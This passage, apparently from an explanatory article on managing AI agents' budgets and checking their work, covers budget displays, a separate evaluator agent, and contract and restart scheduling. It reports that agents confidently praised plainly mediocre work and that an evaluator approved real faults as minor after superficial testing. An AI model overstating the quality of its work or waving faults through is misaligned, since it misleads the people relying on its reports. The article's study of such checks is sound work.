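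Besides supplying numbers, the tracker began with advice on how to use the tools at different budget levels, and every note included an instruction to make the best use of the agent's resources. Liu and colleagues therefore haven't shown that knowing the budget caused the improvement. They could test this by giving some agents the advice without the numbers.

Displaying the remaining budget can correct an agent's estimate of how much it has left, because the harness can record the limit and subtract the amount used. It can't correct the agent's estimate of how much a task will need in the same way, because that depends on work the agent hasn't done yet. An agent that sees it has 12,000 tokens left will still turn down a rewrite if it wrongly thinks the rewrite will take 30,000.

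Lin and colleagues' models likewise knew how much they had used but still tended to underestimate how much more they would need.

A harness could add a forecast to the display. In the warehouse task, which has a fixed number of turns, Lin and colleagues compared the agents' forecasts with a simple rule, which assumes that each remaining turn will use as much as the average turn so far. The agents usually forecast storage space better than the rule did, especially early on, but the rule was often as good at forecasting money. For most coding tasks, nobody knows the number of turns in advance, so the harness would need something more like TokenCast.

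The display for time can be as simple as a timestamp. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's agents already used this kind of clue to judge how long they had worked.

### Asking another agent to judge the work

Clocks and token counts don't measure the quality of an agent's work. The Anthropic engineer who dropped context resets also found that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. The engineer therefore had one agent build an application and a separate agent evaluate it.

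Besides reading the code, the evaluator opened the application in a browser and clicked through it as a user would. Before each stage, the two agents agreed on what the builder would produce and how the evaluator would test it. One stage, which covered a level editor for a video game, had 27 criteria. If any of the evaluator's scores fell below a fixed threshold, the builder got a list of faults and had to try again.

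The engineer compared the full system with a single agent by asking each to build a program for making retro video games. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the game didn't respond to the controls. The full system cost more than 20 times as much and produced a game that the engineer could play, although one wall was too high to jump past. Besides the evaluator, the full system had a planning agent that expanded the one-sentence request into 16 features, so we can't credit the whole improvement to the evaluator.

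Separating the two roles did not by itself make the evaluator strict. At first, it would find a real fault, reason that it was minor, and approve the work. Its tests were also superficial. Over several rounds, the engineer read the evaluator's logs, found cases where they disagreed with its judgment, and rewrote its instructions. The evaluator still missed small layout problems and bugs in features that were harder to reach. This fits Kaddour and colleagues' finding that separate copies of a model greatly overrated finished repairs.

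The engineer found it much easier to make a separate evaluator skeptical than to make a builder critical of its own work. A skeptical evaluator can raise the share of approved work that is right. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 60% of a builder's work is right. If a lenient evaluator approves 95% of the right work and 60% of the wrong work, about 70% of what it approves is right. If a stricter evaluator approves 90% of the right work and 20% of the wrong work, that share rises to about 87%.

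With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer had the evaluator check the work only at the end of a building session. In a music production program, the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. The whole build took about four hours and cost $124. The engineer decided that the evaluator was an unnecessary expense for simpler tasks, which the new model could do reliably alone.

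### What the methods still assume

The doubling schedule guarantees a quarter only if the interruption comes after the first contract has finished. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024) points out that no schedule can guarantee anything without some assumption of this kind. The agent also has to stop each contract on time. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely kept to a requested time, so its harness would have to enforce the limits.

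Restarts help only if the agent can recognize a correct answer. A proof checker can do this, but an agent that overrates its finished repairs would stop at the first wrong repair. Restarting also discards progress, so it doesn't suit a search that rules out options one at a time, such as trying each key in a bunch.

A buffer around a predicted deadline requires a limit on how wrong the prediction can be, and TokenCast requires recorded runs of similar tasks. A budget display relies on the agent reaching the displayed limit before any other, but if the display shows tokens, the agent may run out of time first. A separate evaluator doesn't remove the need for a success estimate, because the person using it has to judge whether the task is too hard for the builder alone.

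Whether a guaranteed quarter of the available time is good enough depends on how quickly the answer improves. In the worked example with quality 100(1 − e^(−t/10)), using a quarter of 100 seconds gives a quality of 92 instead of nearly 100, while using a quarter of 20 seconds gives 39 instead of 86. In the second case, the guarantee gives up too much quality if the agent has reasonable evidence about its deadline.

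*Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* (Zilberstein et al.) shows how to choose the best sequence of contracts when the agent knows the probabilities of different deadlines. *Restart Schedules for Ensembles of Problem Instances* (Streeter, Golovin and Smith, 2007) does something similar for restarts by choosing one schedule for a whole set of problems. These methods can do much better on average than a universal schedule, but they lose its protection if the information is wrong.

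Suppose the delivery driver is equally likely to leave after ten seconds or a minute. A route planner given these odds can run a ten-second contract and then a 50-second one. The doubling schedule would have finished only a 4-second contract after ten seconds and a 16-second one after a minute. If contracts of 4, 10, 16 and 50 seconds score 0.86, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.975, the tailored schedule averages about 0.95 and the doubling schedule 0.90.

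But if the driver sometimes leaves after nine seconds, the tailored schedule scores 0 on those days and the doubling schedule scores 0.86. The tailored schedule is still better on average unless this happens more than about 5% of the time.
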